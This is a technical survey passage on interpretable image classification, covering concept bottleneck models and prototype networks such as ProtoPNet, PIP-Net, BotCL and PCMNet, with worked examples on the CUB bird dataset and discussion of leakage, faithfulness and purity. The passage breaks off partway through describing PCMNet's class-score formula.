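# Discovering and naming visual concepts with prototypes in concept bottleneck models

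## Concept bottlenecks, prototypes and what visual grounding requires

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first scores an image on a list of concepts, meaning visual properties such as "striped wing" or "yellow bill", and then predicts the class from those scores only. This is meant to let a person inspect the decision and correct it when a score is wrong. With images, this only works if the score for "yellow bill" depends on the bill. Visual grounding is the link from a concept to the image regions that count as evidence for it. A bottleneck does not provide that link by itself, and prototypes are one way to add it. A prototype is a stored vector, often displayed as a small image patch, that the model compares with parts of new images.

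### Two maps and a correction

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned an older idea into a general method. One map, g, takes an image x to a vector of k concept scores, and a second map, f, takes those scores to a class, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Since f receives only the scores, the image can affect the predicted class only through them. The method resizes one layer of an ordinary network to k neurons and adds a loss term that trains each neuron to match one labelled concept. It needs training images that people have labelled with both concepts and classes.

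Suppose a toy model has to tell two cuckoos apart from three concepts (the numbers are invented):

| | Model's scores | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| yellow bill | 0.7 | 0 |
| black bill | 0.2 | 1 |
| brown back | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Yellow-billed cuckoo = 2 × yellow bill + brown back | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Black-billed cuckoo = 2 × black bill + brown back | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The model predicts "yellow-billed cuckoo". A birder who can see that the bill is black replaces the two bill scores, and f runs again on the edited list. The prediction changes without any retraining.

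Koh and colleagues call correcting a model's concept scores an intervention. They simulated it on bird photographs by replacing whole groups of related scores, such as all the wing colours, with the true labels. Accuracy rose substantially, though a large gain required replacing several groups. How much a correction helps depends on how f was trained. In the "independent" version, f trains on the true concept labels; in the "sequential" version, it trains on g's predictions; and in the "joint" version, f and g train together, with a weight λ on the concept loss. The independent version gained most from corrections, as one would expect, because its f had trained on true values. In one joint model for grading knee X-rays, with λ set very low, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the model's scores had drifted away from the labelled concepts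 and f had adapted to those scores.

### The bird photographs behind most of the evidence

CUB-200-2011 (Caltech-UCSD Birds, or CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes/no attributes, the positions of 15 body parts, and a flag for whether each part is visible. The part positions make the dataset useful for work on grounding because researchers can check whether the region offered as evidence for a wing concept lies on the wing.

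The attribute labels are less reliable because each annotation came from a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues dealt with this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings in the data, every crow photograph is labeled "black wing". They then dropped attributes that held in fewer than ten species, which left 112. CBM evaluations generally use this cleaned version.

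Because of the vote, all photographs of a species share one concept vector, so a network that recognises the species can get all 112 concepts right without looking for any of them. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels agree with what annotators saw on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Annotator mistakes explain part of the disagreement, but agreement rises only to about 84% when only the most certain annotations count. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues matched about 97% of the voted labels. A network that followed the visible evidence in each photograph should score well below that, so some of the 97% presumably comes from recognising the species.

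In the same audit, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the per-image concept labels, without the images. The best one identified the correct species 37.5% of the time, whereas the reported accuracies of widely used CBMs exceed 70%. A gap that large needs an explanation, even though the researchers treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a graded score can carry legitimate detail that a yes/no label discards.

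### What a concept's name guarantees

Labelling images with concepts is slow and expensive, so later work replaced the human labels with the output of other models. This work usually relies on CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. CLIP was trained on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet (*Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, 2026). Training pulls matching images and texts close together in a shared vector space, here called CLIP space, so the similarity between an image vector and a phrase vector can roughly measure how well the phrase fits the image.

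Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the standard version:

1. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the features that matter most in recognising each class, then deleted phrases that were too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of each other, or absent from the training images according to CLIP.
2. They computed the CLIP similarity between every training image and every remaining phrase. These numbers stand in for human labels.
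3. They trained a linear projection from the features of an existing network (the backbone) to one neuron per phrase, so that each neuron's activations across the training images follow CLIP's scores for its phrase. The similarity measure cubes the standardised activations, which gives most weight to the strongest matches. Neurons that scored below 0.45 on held-out images were out.
4. They fitted a sparse linear layer from concepts to classes, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

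On CUB this gave 74.3% accuracy with 211 concepts and no concept labels, compared with 76.7% for the original network. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still gets its concepts from GPT-4, using nearly the same prompts and several of the same filters.

None of these four steps uses the location of a concept within an image. A neuron is named "long bill" because its activations rise and fall with CLIP's score for that phrase over whole images. Anything that appears with long bills in the training set, such as long legs or a mudflat, could produce the same pattern.

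Linear CBMs can classify images accurately even when their concepts are irrelevant. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept list with random letter strings, and then with vocabulary from Roman law. Linear CBMs still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs from 100 everyday categories. If h(x) is the backbone's feature vector, a linear concept layer computes W₁h(x) and a linear classifier on top computes W₂W₁h(x), which is a single linear map of h(x). Given enough concepts, the second layer can compensate for whatever the first one does, so accuracy need not depend on the concept names. When Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinearity inside the concept layer, an irrelevant list lowered accuracy by roughly 25 percentage points.

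So high accuracy is no evidence that the names fit, though they still might. A neuron called "yellow bill" may respond reliably to yellow bills even in a model that would have classified just as accurately with gibberish names. Only a test of that neuron can show whether it does.

A related problem is concept leakage, in which concept scores carry class information beyond what the concept's name expresses. For example, the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 for "yellow bill" might encode the species and have little to do with the bill. Rounding the scores to yes or no is a common remedy, but with CUB's voted labels even a rounded vector can identify the species. To find where the extra information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues froze the concept scores of several models and trained a linear probe to predict the species from them. The probe reached 72% accuracy with ResNet50, a convolutional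 network that takes in most or all of the image. With a network whose features each depend on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 43%, not far from the 37.5% that the annotations support. Training the patch-based model on species and concepts together raised the probe's accuracy to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%. The researchers acknowledge that changing the backbone may alter more than the field of view, so the comparison doesn't exactly isolate the field of view's effect on leakage.

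Leakage is not always a defect. If the concept list omits whatever separates two species, a model that accurately tells them apart must use information beyond the listed concepts. Saralajew and colleagues accept this argument and ask only that researchers identify the source of that information before crediting the accuracy to the concepts.

### Patches, masks and heatmaps

A backbone does not have to reduce an image to one vector. Before the final pooling step it holds a grid of vectors, one for each position, and these are the patch features. A prototype model compares each of them with a stored vector p and keeps the best match:

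score(x) = max over positions (u, v) of similarity(z(u, v), p),

where z(u, v) is the patch feature at that position. The position of the maximum gives a region to display, and the displayed comparison is itself a step in computing the score. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey, describe a concept as an abstraction of what several samples have in common, and note that the easiest way to communicate an unlabelled concept is to show examples of it. They also mention the weak point. Shown two things that are both red and round, a person may take the colour to be what matters when the network matched the shape.

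The quality of the patch features matters a lot. DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, is a popular source because its patch features separate object parts and match them across images (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026, *Keeping Parts Honest*). Segmentation models are another starting point. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), for example, takes a point or a box as a prompt and returns a mask that outlines an object or part. Masks have cleaner borders than grid cells, but they aren't labeled with names.

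CLIP can match words to regions as well as to whole images. One way is to encode a cropped region and look for nearby phrases in CLIP space. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) instead drew a red circle around each position of a grid in turn, encoded each marked image, and compared the result with every concept phrase. This produces a map for each concept, whereas an ordinary CBM gives each concept a single score for the whole image.

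Grad-CAM draws a heatmap for a trained network. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of a chosen output with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. Bright areas are where the features push the output up. Benou and Riklin Raviv warn that gradient-based maps are sensitive to noise in the gradients, and Tomczyk and colleagues cite work showing that heatmaps computed after training can be insensitive to the model's own weights. A Grad-CAM map that highlights a wing is therefore fairly weak evidence that the wing affected the output, though it is a reason to test whether it did.

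### Three questions for every system

Systems that combine prototypes with a bottleneck differ at nearly every stage, but three questions apply to all of them. The first is how image regions become concepts, whether the network finds them while it learns the classes or someone clusters patches or masks beforehand. The second is how a concept gets a name, if it gets one. The third is whether a concept with both a region and a name is stable and faithful.

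The last question covers several easily confused properties. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) defines two of them, consistency and stability, by matching each prototype's region in each image to an annotated body part. Consistency is the extent to which a prototype marks the same part in different images. Stability is the extent to which it still marks the same part after the image is slightly perturbed; *Tell me why* (2025) specifies perturbations invisible to the human eye. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports both as the percentage of prototypes that pass. Classification accuracy is a poor guide to either property. In *OPAL* (2026), removing the components that keep prototypes distinct and confined to one region barely changed accuracy on CUB but markedly lowered both scores.

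Consistency and stability describe one trained network, so they don't measure reproducibility across runs, which is whether retraining with another random seed yields the same prototypes. A second run could replace a wing-bar prototype with one for the eye ring, and both networks could still score perfectly on consistency and stability. Reproducibility matters most for claims that a method *discovered* a concept in the data, since a concept that appears under one seed but not another may owe more to the seed than to the data.

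### Faithful to the scores, or to the image

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its decision. In a CBM, it applies separately to the step from image to concepts and the step from concepts to prediction.

A linear last layer shows exactly how much each concept score contributes to the classification. In the cuckoo example, "yellow bill" contributes 1.4 and "brown back" 0.9, which add up to the full 2.3. Some variants, such as concept embedding models, lose this exact breakdown because they attach an internal vector to each concept and classify from those vectors. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, such a model reached 76.9% on CUB, but a linear probe given only the displayed scores reached 69.7%. A probe on the internal vectors recovered most of the difference.

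A concept bottleneck model's explanation can misrepresent how the image produced the concept scores, even when the calculation from scores to prediction is exact. The 0.7 score for "yellow bill" may be based on the tail or the background. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that CBM concepts correspond to nothing semantically meaningful in the input, and Saralajew and colleagues found models that score wing and tail concepts mostly from the head.

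Tomczyk and colleagues offer a strict standard for this side, calling an attribution region-faithful if the evidence it credits to a region comes from that region alone. The standard is clear and testable, but it suits some concepts better than others. A bill is long relative to a head, so a model that looks only at the bill may not have enough information to judge its length. In the audit, concept accuracy fell from 96% with ResNet50 to 90% with patches of 33 pixels and 76% with patches of 9, because very small patches don't cover enough of the image to capture shapes and patterns. Tomczyk and colleagues partly address this problem by adding separate terms for pairs of parts and crediting each term to its pair.

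The two kinds call for different experiments. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes correcting a predicted concept from editing the raw input so that the concept appears or disappears. Correcting the score tests only f, while editing the picture, say by covering the bill, also tests g and can show whether the score depends on the bill.

Saralajew and colleagues argue that a failure on the image side also undermines corrections, though they did not test interventions directly. If the "yellow bill" score tracks the species, f learns to use it as evidence of species. A birder who looks at the bill and sets the score to zero then enters a number whose meaning differs from the one f trained on. The answer may flip anyway, but she could not tell from the screen that it flipped for a different reason. High consistency and stability would not rule this out, because a prototype can mark the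 bill in every photograph, with or without noise, while a transformer's patch feature at that spot has absorbed evidence from the rest of the bird.

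## ProtoPNet and PIP-Net: learning prototypical parts

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, made part prototypes popular in image classification. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *This Looks Like That* and trained it on the CUB photographs using only species labels, with no labels for a bird's attributes or the locations of its parts. Its explanations pair a region of the new photograph with a patch from a training photograph and give a similarity score for the pair. PIP-Net, a later design, keeps this form of explanation but learns and uses its prototypes differently. Both networks leave their prototypes unnamed.

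### From a photograph to a class score

ProtoPNet's convolutional backbone turns a 224 × 224 pixel photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patch features. Each of these 49 features is a vector with 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on the version. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as a patch feature.

For a patch feature z and a prototype p, the network computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² and turns it into a similarity:

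similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the two vectors coincide. With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the values are:

| Squared distance d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

The curve is steep near zero. Reducing d² from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 points, while reducing it from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6, so a few very close matches can outweigh many weak ones.

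Each prototype now has 49 similarities, one per grid cell. Max pooling keeps only the largest, so a feature that appears twice in the photograph counts no more than one that appears once. A linear layer then multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by class weights and adds them up.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 on a prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights and only these two prototypes, the clay-colored sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53.

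To show where a match occurred, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values. This treats a grid cell as if it described only the pixels underneath it, but Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the prototypes draw on the entire image.

### Clusters, separation and projection

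Training has three stages. In the first, the class weights stay fixed while the backbone and the prototypes learn together. The loss is the usual classification loss plus two weighted terms:

- **Clst**, the clustering loss, is the squared distance from an image's closest patch to the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images.
- **Sep**, the separation loss, is minus the squared distance from an image's closest patch to the closest prototype of any other class, averaged in the same way.

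Suppose the smallest squared distance between any patch in a photograph of a crow and any crow prototype is 0.2, and the smallest to any other species' prototype is 0.5. The photograph contributes 0.2 to Clst and −0.5 to Sep. Training lowers both numbers by moving crow patches towards crow prototypes and away from those of other species.

ProtoPNet's separation loss (Sep) and negative class weights both penalise prototypes that respond to features shared across classes. A crow prototype that responds to black bills, for example, also responds to every other black-billed species. Chen and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted prototypes characteristic of one class. But most entries on a birder's checklist are properties that many species share, so ProtoPNet's training discourages the kind of concept a CBM normally uses.

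After the first stage, a prototype is a point in feature space that may not match the feature of any real patch. An earlier prototype network by Li and colleagues used a decoder to turn such points into pictures, but according to Chen and colleagues, it failed to produce realistic ones for natural photographs. ProtoPNet's second stage, prototype projection, avoids the decoder by replacing each prototype with the nearest patch feature from the training images of the same class. The network can then display the patch that the feature came from.

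Moving the prototypes can change predictions, but Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class leads by a large enough margin. They showed that projection then shifts each class score by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, limits the movement. The lead must be at least twice this bound. With ten prototypes per class, that is about 14 points or more, however small the movement. Predictions with a smaller lead may well survive too, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 where training starts with −0.5.

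The third stage refits only the class weights, with a penalty that pushes the weights between each class and other classes' prototypes towards zero. The penalty is meant to remove reasoning such as "it is a crow because it doesn't look like a gull".

Some prototypes end up on the background. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so they pruned prototypes that fit this pattern. This pruning seems to have little effect. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller retrained ProtoPNet and applied the same rule in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025). About 1,890 of the 2,000 prototypes remained, and the share of highlighted area that fell on the background hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between their runs.

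On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet reached 79.2% accuracy with a ResNet-34 backbone, against 82.3% for an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. With VGG-19, an older backbone, ProtoPNet was more accurate, at 78.0% against 75.1%. The largest loss over six backbones was 3.5 points. These original figures are now mostly of historical interest, but they countered a common worry at the time that a network restricted to comparisons with prototypes would classify much worse.

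### Does this look like that to people?

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) explains why researchers regard ProtoPNet as inherently interpretable: the class layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the linear layer and the reliance on prototype scores, but not that the prototypes are meaningful or that a person would agree with the matches.

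Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with people in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), which covers four methods: ProtoPNet, Grad-CAM heatmaps, BagNet (which adds up evidence from small image regions) and ProtoTree (which arranges prototypes in a decision tree). The researchers ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used bird species and hid the class names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical detail, showed participants the matched pairs of patches and asked them to rate how similar each pair looked.

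In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at identifying wrong predictions. The other methods had the same problem. On birds, the gap between the two acceptance rates was about 20 points for ProtoPNet, the widest of the four methods, and about 5 points for Grad-CAM.

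Participants could less easily pass the distinction task by simply trusting the network. They saw explanations for four candidate classes side by side and had to pick the correct one. On photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Grad-CAM did better, at 71.2%, and ProtoTree worse, at 33.8%. ProtoPNet's patch pairs therefore carry usable information for a layperson, but nearly half the time they were not enough to identify the correct class.

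Kim and colleagues also compared participants' similarity ratings with the networks' own scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06. For ProtoPNet they calculated rank correlations of −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task, and concluded that human and model judgements diverge. The ProtoPNet evidence looks weaker than that conclusion suggests. The p-values match a test on only ten data points, presumably the ten prototypes of an explanation in order of rank. If rank 1 is the best match, agreement would produce a negative coefficient, and −0.52 would indicate moderate agreement, though ten points are too few to be sure.

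The participants were not birders, and Kim and colleagues say that a better study would use domain experts. An ornithologist might see a resemblance between two wing bars that a layperson misses, or might notice more quickly that there is none.

### What PIP-Net changes

In the *PIP-Net* paper, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) trace the mismatch between network similarity and human similarity to ProtoPNet's training. In their example, two children in a clip-art scene are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A person would want separate prototypes for suns and dogs, but a network trained like ProtoPNet could learn a single prototype for both. The clustering loss only requires each happy picture to have some patch near some "happy" prototype, so the backbone can satisfy it perfectly by mapping suns and dogs to the same point in feature space.

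PIP-Net (Patch-based Intuitive Prototypes Network) therefore begins by learning, without class labels, which image patches count as the same. To make the training pairs, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*) first shear, rotate or shift an image, then make two copies and alter the brightness, sharpness, hue or contrast of each separately. A slight random crop adds further variation. The same position in the two copies still shows roughly the same part of the bird, and a person would still call the two patches alike.

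The backbone turns each copy into a grid of vectors with D entries, and a softmax makes the entries at each position sum to 1. Each entry is the probability that the patch at that position belongs to a particular prototype. A prototype is an output channel of the network, and PIP-Net displays it using the training patches that activate it most. Unlike ProtoPNet, PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors to compare patches with, so it needs no projection step.

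If z′ and z″ are the vectors at the same position in the two copies, the alignment loss is −log(z′ · z″), averaged over positions. Suppose there are three prototypes. If both vectors are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their dot product is about 0.96 and the loss is about 0.04. If both are (0.5, 0.5, 0), they still match exactly, but the dot product is only 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. A low loss therefore requires the two vectors to match and to be near one-hot, meaning that each patch belongs almost entirely to one prototype.

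Assigning every patch in every image to the same prototype would be a trivial solution. A second term, the tanh loss, discourages this. For each prototype, it adds up the presence scores over a batch of images, applies the tanh function, which levels off quickly towards 1, and penalises values near zero. A prototype that never appears in the batch incurs a large penalty, but the penalty is almost the same for one that appears in three images as for one that appears in thirty. Nauta and colleagues wanted to let prototypes differ in frequency because some things, such as sky, are more common than others.

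After ten epochs of this pretraining, PIP-Net trains for another 60 with a classification loss added. Max pooling gives each prototype one presence score between 0 and 1. A linear layer, which differs from ProtoPNet's in several ways, then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class.

In PIP-Net, any class can use any prototype. ProtoPNet must learn a wing bar separately for each species that has one, whereas PIP-Net can learn it once and give it a weight for each of those species. Sharing prototypes also removes the pressure from ProtoPNet's separation loss against learning properties that classes have in common.

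PIP-Net's weights can't be negative, so a prototype can only count in favour of a class. ProtoPNet discouraged negative evidence with a penalty but didn't rule it out. If none of the relevant prototypes appears, every PIP-Net class score stays near zero, and the user can read this as "none of the above". With thresholds set to accept 95% of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on cats and dogs accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs as pets.

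During training, PIP-Net passes each class score s through log(s² + 1), which reduces the reward for large scores and so encourages the removal of weights that contribute little. On CUB, more than 99% of the weights ended up at zero, and a typical prediction used four or five prototypes for the predicted class, whereas a full ProtoPNet explanation involves 2,000.

Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that this simplicity limits which classes PIP-Net can tell apart. The model detects whether a prototype is present but not how many times it appears, so it can't separate two classes that differ only in the number of some part.

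### Purity, and what it leaves out

Nauta and colleagues introduced a measure called purity to check whether the prototypes had become more coherent. For each prototype, they take the ten images that activate it most, cut out the matching 32 × 32 patch from each, and look up which of CUB's annotated body parts have their centre inside the patch. Purity is the fraction of the ten patches that contain the same part, counting left and right eyes, for instance, as one part. If nine of the ten patches contain a bill, the prototype's purity is 0.9.

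| CUB results from Nauta and colleagues | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net, ResNet50 | PIP-Net, ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 82.0% | 84.3% |
| Prototypes in the model | 2,000 | 731 | 495 |
| Purity on test images | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Purity before training on classes | – | 0.29 | 0.60 |

PIP-Net's training method does not account for all of the rise in purity from 0.46 to 0.93. The ProtoPNet in that comparison used a ResNet, and PIP-Net reached 0.65 with a ResNet. The rest of the gain came with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional backbone. Nauta and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt helps because it cuts the image into patches at the start and has fewer channels, 768 against 2,048. The accuracy comparison has a similar problem, because ProtoPNet's 79.2% is the old ResNet-34 figure, while the PIP-Net backbones had also been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

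Pretraining on augmented pairs was supposed to produce prototypes that people would see as coherent before the model learned from class labels. The last row of the table shows that this partly worked with ConvNeXt, but with ResNet50 the prototypes had a purity of 0.29, well below ProtoPNet's. Learning the species then raised purity considerably with both backbones, so class labels seem to help coherence even though they can also put it at risk.

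Schlinge and colleagues compared the models more evenly by giving each the same ResNet-50 backbone, the same 7 × 7 grid and their own training schedule. PIP-Net still had the best accuracy on CUB, 74.0% against 70.2% for ProtoPNet, and used 858 prototypes. But about 68 of them were active in an average image, compared with the 12 that Nauta and colleagues reported for ResNet50. Part of the difference comes from counting, because Schlinge and colleagues measured activity relative to the strongest prototype in the image and included prototypes irrelevant to every class. Even so, a grid of 49 cells can activate at most 49 prototypes if each cell belongs to exactly one. With 68 active, many cells must have been split between prototypes, so their assignments were not close to one-hot. Nauta and colleagues used a finer grid of 28 × 28 overlapping patches, which may matter more than an implementation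 detail usually does.

The same study found that PIP-Net's prototypes covered more background than ProtoPNet's did. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that a plausible reason is that PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes. Water or foliage appears behind many species, so it makes a poor prototype for any one class, but it can easily become a prototype shared by several, just as a wing bar can.

Purity has limits as a measure of meaning, too. On CUB, it covers only a prototype's ten strongest matches, and the prototype could be coherent there but erratic further down the list. On PartImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with outlined parts, Nauta and colleagues counted every patch with a presence score above 0.5 and still found a purity of 92%, although a patch only had to overlap the part to be scored as a match. Purity can also be too strict. A prototype for anything bright blue may be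 clear to a person but score badly because blue occurs on wings, heads and tails.

More importantly for concepts, purity only measures whether a prototype's patches show the same body part. If ten patches all show the wing of a blue bird, the prototype has a purity of 1 whether the network matched the colour, the feather pattern or the outline. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this ambiguity in ProtoPNet by adding an explanation to each prototype after training. Noise and JPEG compression can also change ProtoPNet's matches without changing what a person sees, which raises a related doubt about what the network is matching.

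### A bottleneck without names

*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes prototype networks and CBMs with one set of equations. In both, the final layer receives only a vector of scores computed from the backbone's features. Structurally, then, ProtoPNet and PIP-Net are bottleneck models. Their final layer is linear, so each score's contribution is as easy to read off as in the cuckoo example.

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net don't define what each prototype's score means. In a CBM with human labels, people decide in advance that a unit stands for a concept such as "yellow bill" and label which photographs show it, so researchers can measure how accurately the unit detects yellow bills. A PIP-Net prototype has no such labels to check its scores against. CUB's part positions can show that a prototype usually marks the bill, but not whether marking the bill is correct.

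This also changes how a user can correct the model. A birder who sees a black bill knows that "yellow bill" should be zero. To correct prototype 214, she has to look at its ten patches, guess what they have in common and decide whether the new bird has it. That may be easy when all ten show the same red crown, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net to let users adjust the prototypes, reports that people often encounter prototypes that don't represent a clear concept. A user can still usefully switch off a prototype that plainly marks a pond, since that doesn't require an exact name.

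ProtoPNet is further from a concept model than PIP-Net in this respect. Each of its prototypes belongs to one species, and training penalises resemblance to other species. A high score therefore means something like "this patch is typical of a crow", which identifies the class more than it describes the bird. PIP-Net shares prototypes between classes, so one prototype can represent "black bill" across many species.

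Leaving the prototypes unnamed avoids concept leakage, because leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. The problem returns as soon as someone looks at the ten patches and labels them "yellow bill".

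## BotCL and PCMNet: discovering concepts while training the classifier

A PIP-Net trained on CUB ends up with hundreds of prototypes, which is a lot to look through. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave BotCL (Bottleneck Concept Learner) only 50 concept vectors and trained it to recognise bird species solely from how strongly each concept is present in a photograph. They didn't specify what the concepts should be. PCMNet (Part-Prototypical Concept Mining Network), which Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Patches*, first divides objects into parts and then groups the variants of each part. Both networks discover their concepts while learning the classes, but neither produces names for them.

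### From concept vectors to a class

BotCL's backbone turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patch features. Each concept has one learned vector c, its prototype, which unlike a ProtoPNet prototype need not match any training patch. For bird photographs, BotCL computes a value between 0 and 1 for each concept at each grid cell:

a = σ(Q(c) · K(z)),

where z is the patch feature with its position added, Q and K are small learned networks, and σ is the sigmoid function. The 49 values form the concept's attention map, which a person can lay over the photograph. The concept's presence score comes from adding them up:

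t = tanh(sum of a over all cells).

One cell at 0.9 gives a score of 0.72, and three such cells give 0.99. But 49 cells at 0.02 each give 0.75, even though such a map doesn't highlight any particular region. ProtoPNet avoids this problem by using max pooling.

The presence scores are the classifier's only input, so BotCL is a strict bottleneck. A single linear layer multiplies the scores by class weights, which can be negative, so a concept can count against a class.

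### What the extra losses prevent

With class labels alone, the network could use its 50 scores as an arbitrary code for the species. Wang and colleagues add four terms to the classification loss to make the concepts easier for people to understand:

| Term (default weight) | What it computes | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction or contrastive loss (0.1) | How well the scores redraw the image, or how well they group images by class | Scores that say little about the image |
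| Individual consistency (0.01) | Minus the cosine similarity between the features a concept attends to in different images | One concept covering bills in some images and feet in others |
| Mutual distinctiveness (0.05) | Cosine similarity between the average features of different concepts | Two concepts covering the same thing |
| Quantisation (0.1) | How far each score is from 0 or 1 | Graded scores that carry more than presence or absence |

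The reconstruction loss is ‖D(t) − x‖², where the decoder D reconstructs the image x from the presence scores t alone. This works for handwritten digits, whose strokes are in predictable places, but poorly for bird photographs, because 50 presence scores can't encode where the bird is or what is behind it. BotCL reached 69.3% on CUB with this loss and 74.0% with the contrastive loss.

The contrastive loss compares two images by rescaling each of their scores to run from −1 to 1 and taking the dot product s of the two score lists. The loss is −log σ(s) if the images share a class and −log(1 − σ(s)) if they don't. Training therefore makes scores more similar within a class and less similar between classes. Wang and colleagues call this self-supervision, but note that it uses the same labels as the classification loss.

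If a species has a yellow breast, the loss pushes a photograph taken from behind towards the same "yellow breast" score as one taken from the front, much as the majority vote does with CUB's labels. Shared absences also count as agreement. Two species that each show 5 of the 50 concepts, with none in common, still agree on 40 absences and differ on 10, so s = 30 and the pair's loss is about 30. On its own, the loss favours concepts present in roughly half of the classes, which may be too broad to match many of the features birders use.

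Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues increased the weight of the quantisation term. They explain that BotCL encodes other information in the scores, such as the area a concept occupies. Removing the consistency or distinctiveness term hardly changed accuracy on photographs. They measured only accuracy there, because the photographs come with no correct concepts to compare against, so it's unclear how much these two terms improve the discovered concepts.

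BotCL reached 74.0% accuracy on CUB, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 72.5% for ProtoPNet, which suggests that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy at this scale. Accuracy did drop with more than 200 ImageNet classes.

### PCMNet: parts first, then variants

A patch of a car's headlight does not show whether the network matched the headlight or its shape. Alehdaghi and colleagues try to separate the two in PCMNet. They use "part-prototype" for a region that recurs across images, such as a car's light, and "concept" for a variant of that part, such as a round or rectangular light.

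To find the parts, PCMNet builds on an earlier part-discovery network, *PDiscoNet* (2023). Each cell of the feature grid gets K + 1 scores that sum to 1, one for each of K parts and one for everything else. PCMNet weights the features by a part's scores, passes them through a convolution and averages them into one vector, f, for each part. A centre-clustering loss then organises these vectors around K learned centres:

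L = Σₚ ( [ |fₚ − cₚ| − 0.3 ]₊ + (1/K) Σ_{q≠p} [ 1.5 − |cₚ − c_q| ]₊ ),

where cₚ is the centre for part p and [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. A headlight vector at distance 0.5 from the headlight centre adds 0.2 to the loss, and one at 0.25 adds nothing. The first term is there to stop a part from meaning headlights in one image and wheels in another, while the margin of 0.3 leaves room for headlights that look different. The second term stops two parts from merging by pushing their centres at least 1.5 apart.

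Every five epochs during the middle stage of training, PCMNet collects the vectors for each part within each class and clusters them with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. The average of each cluster is a concept. For a new image, PCMNet computes the cosine similarity between each part's vector and the concepts for that part. The paper calls the resulting list z a concept activation vector. The class scores are

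o = W₁ᵀz + W₂ᵀg + b,

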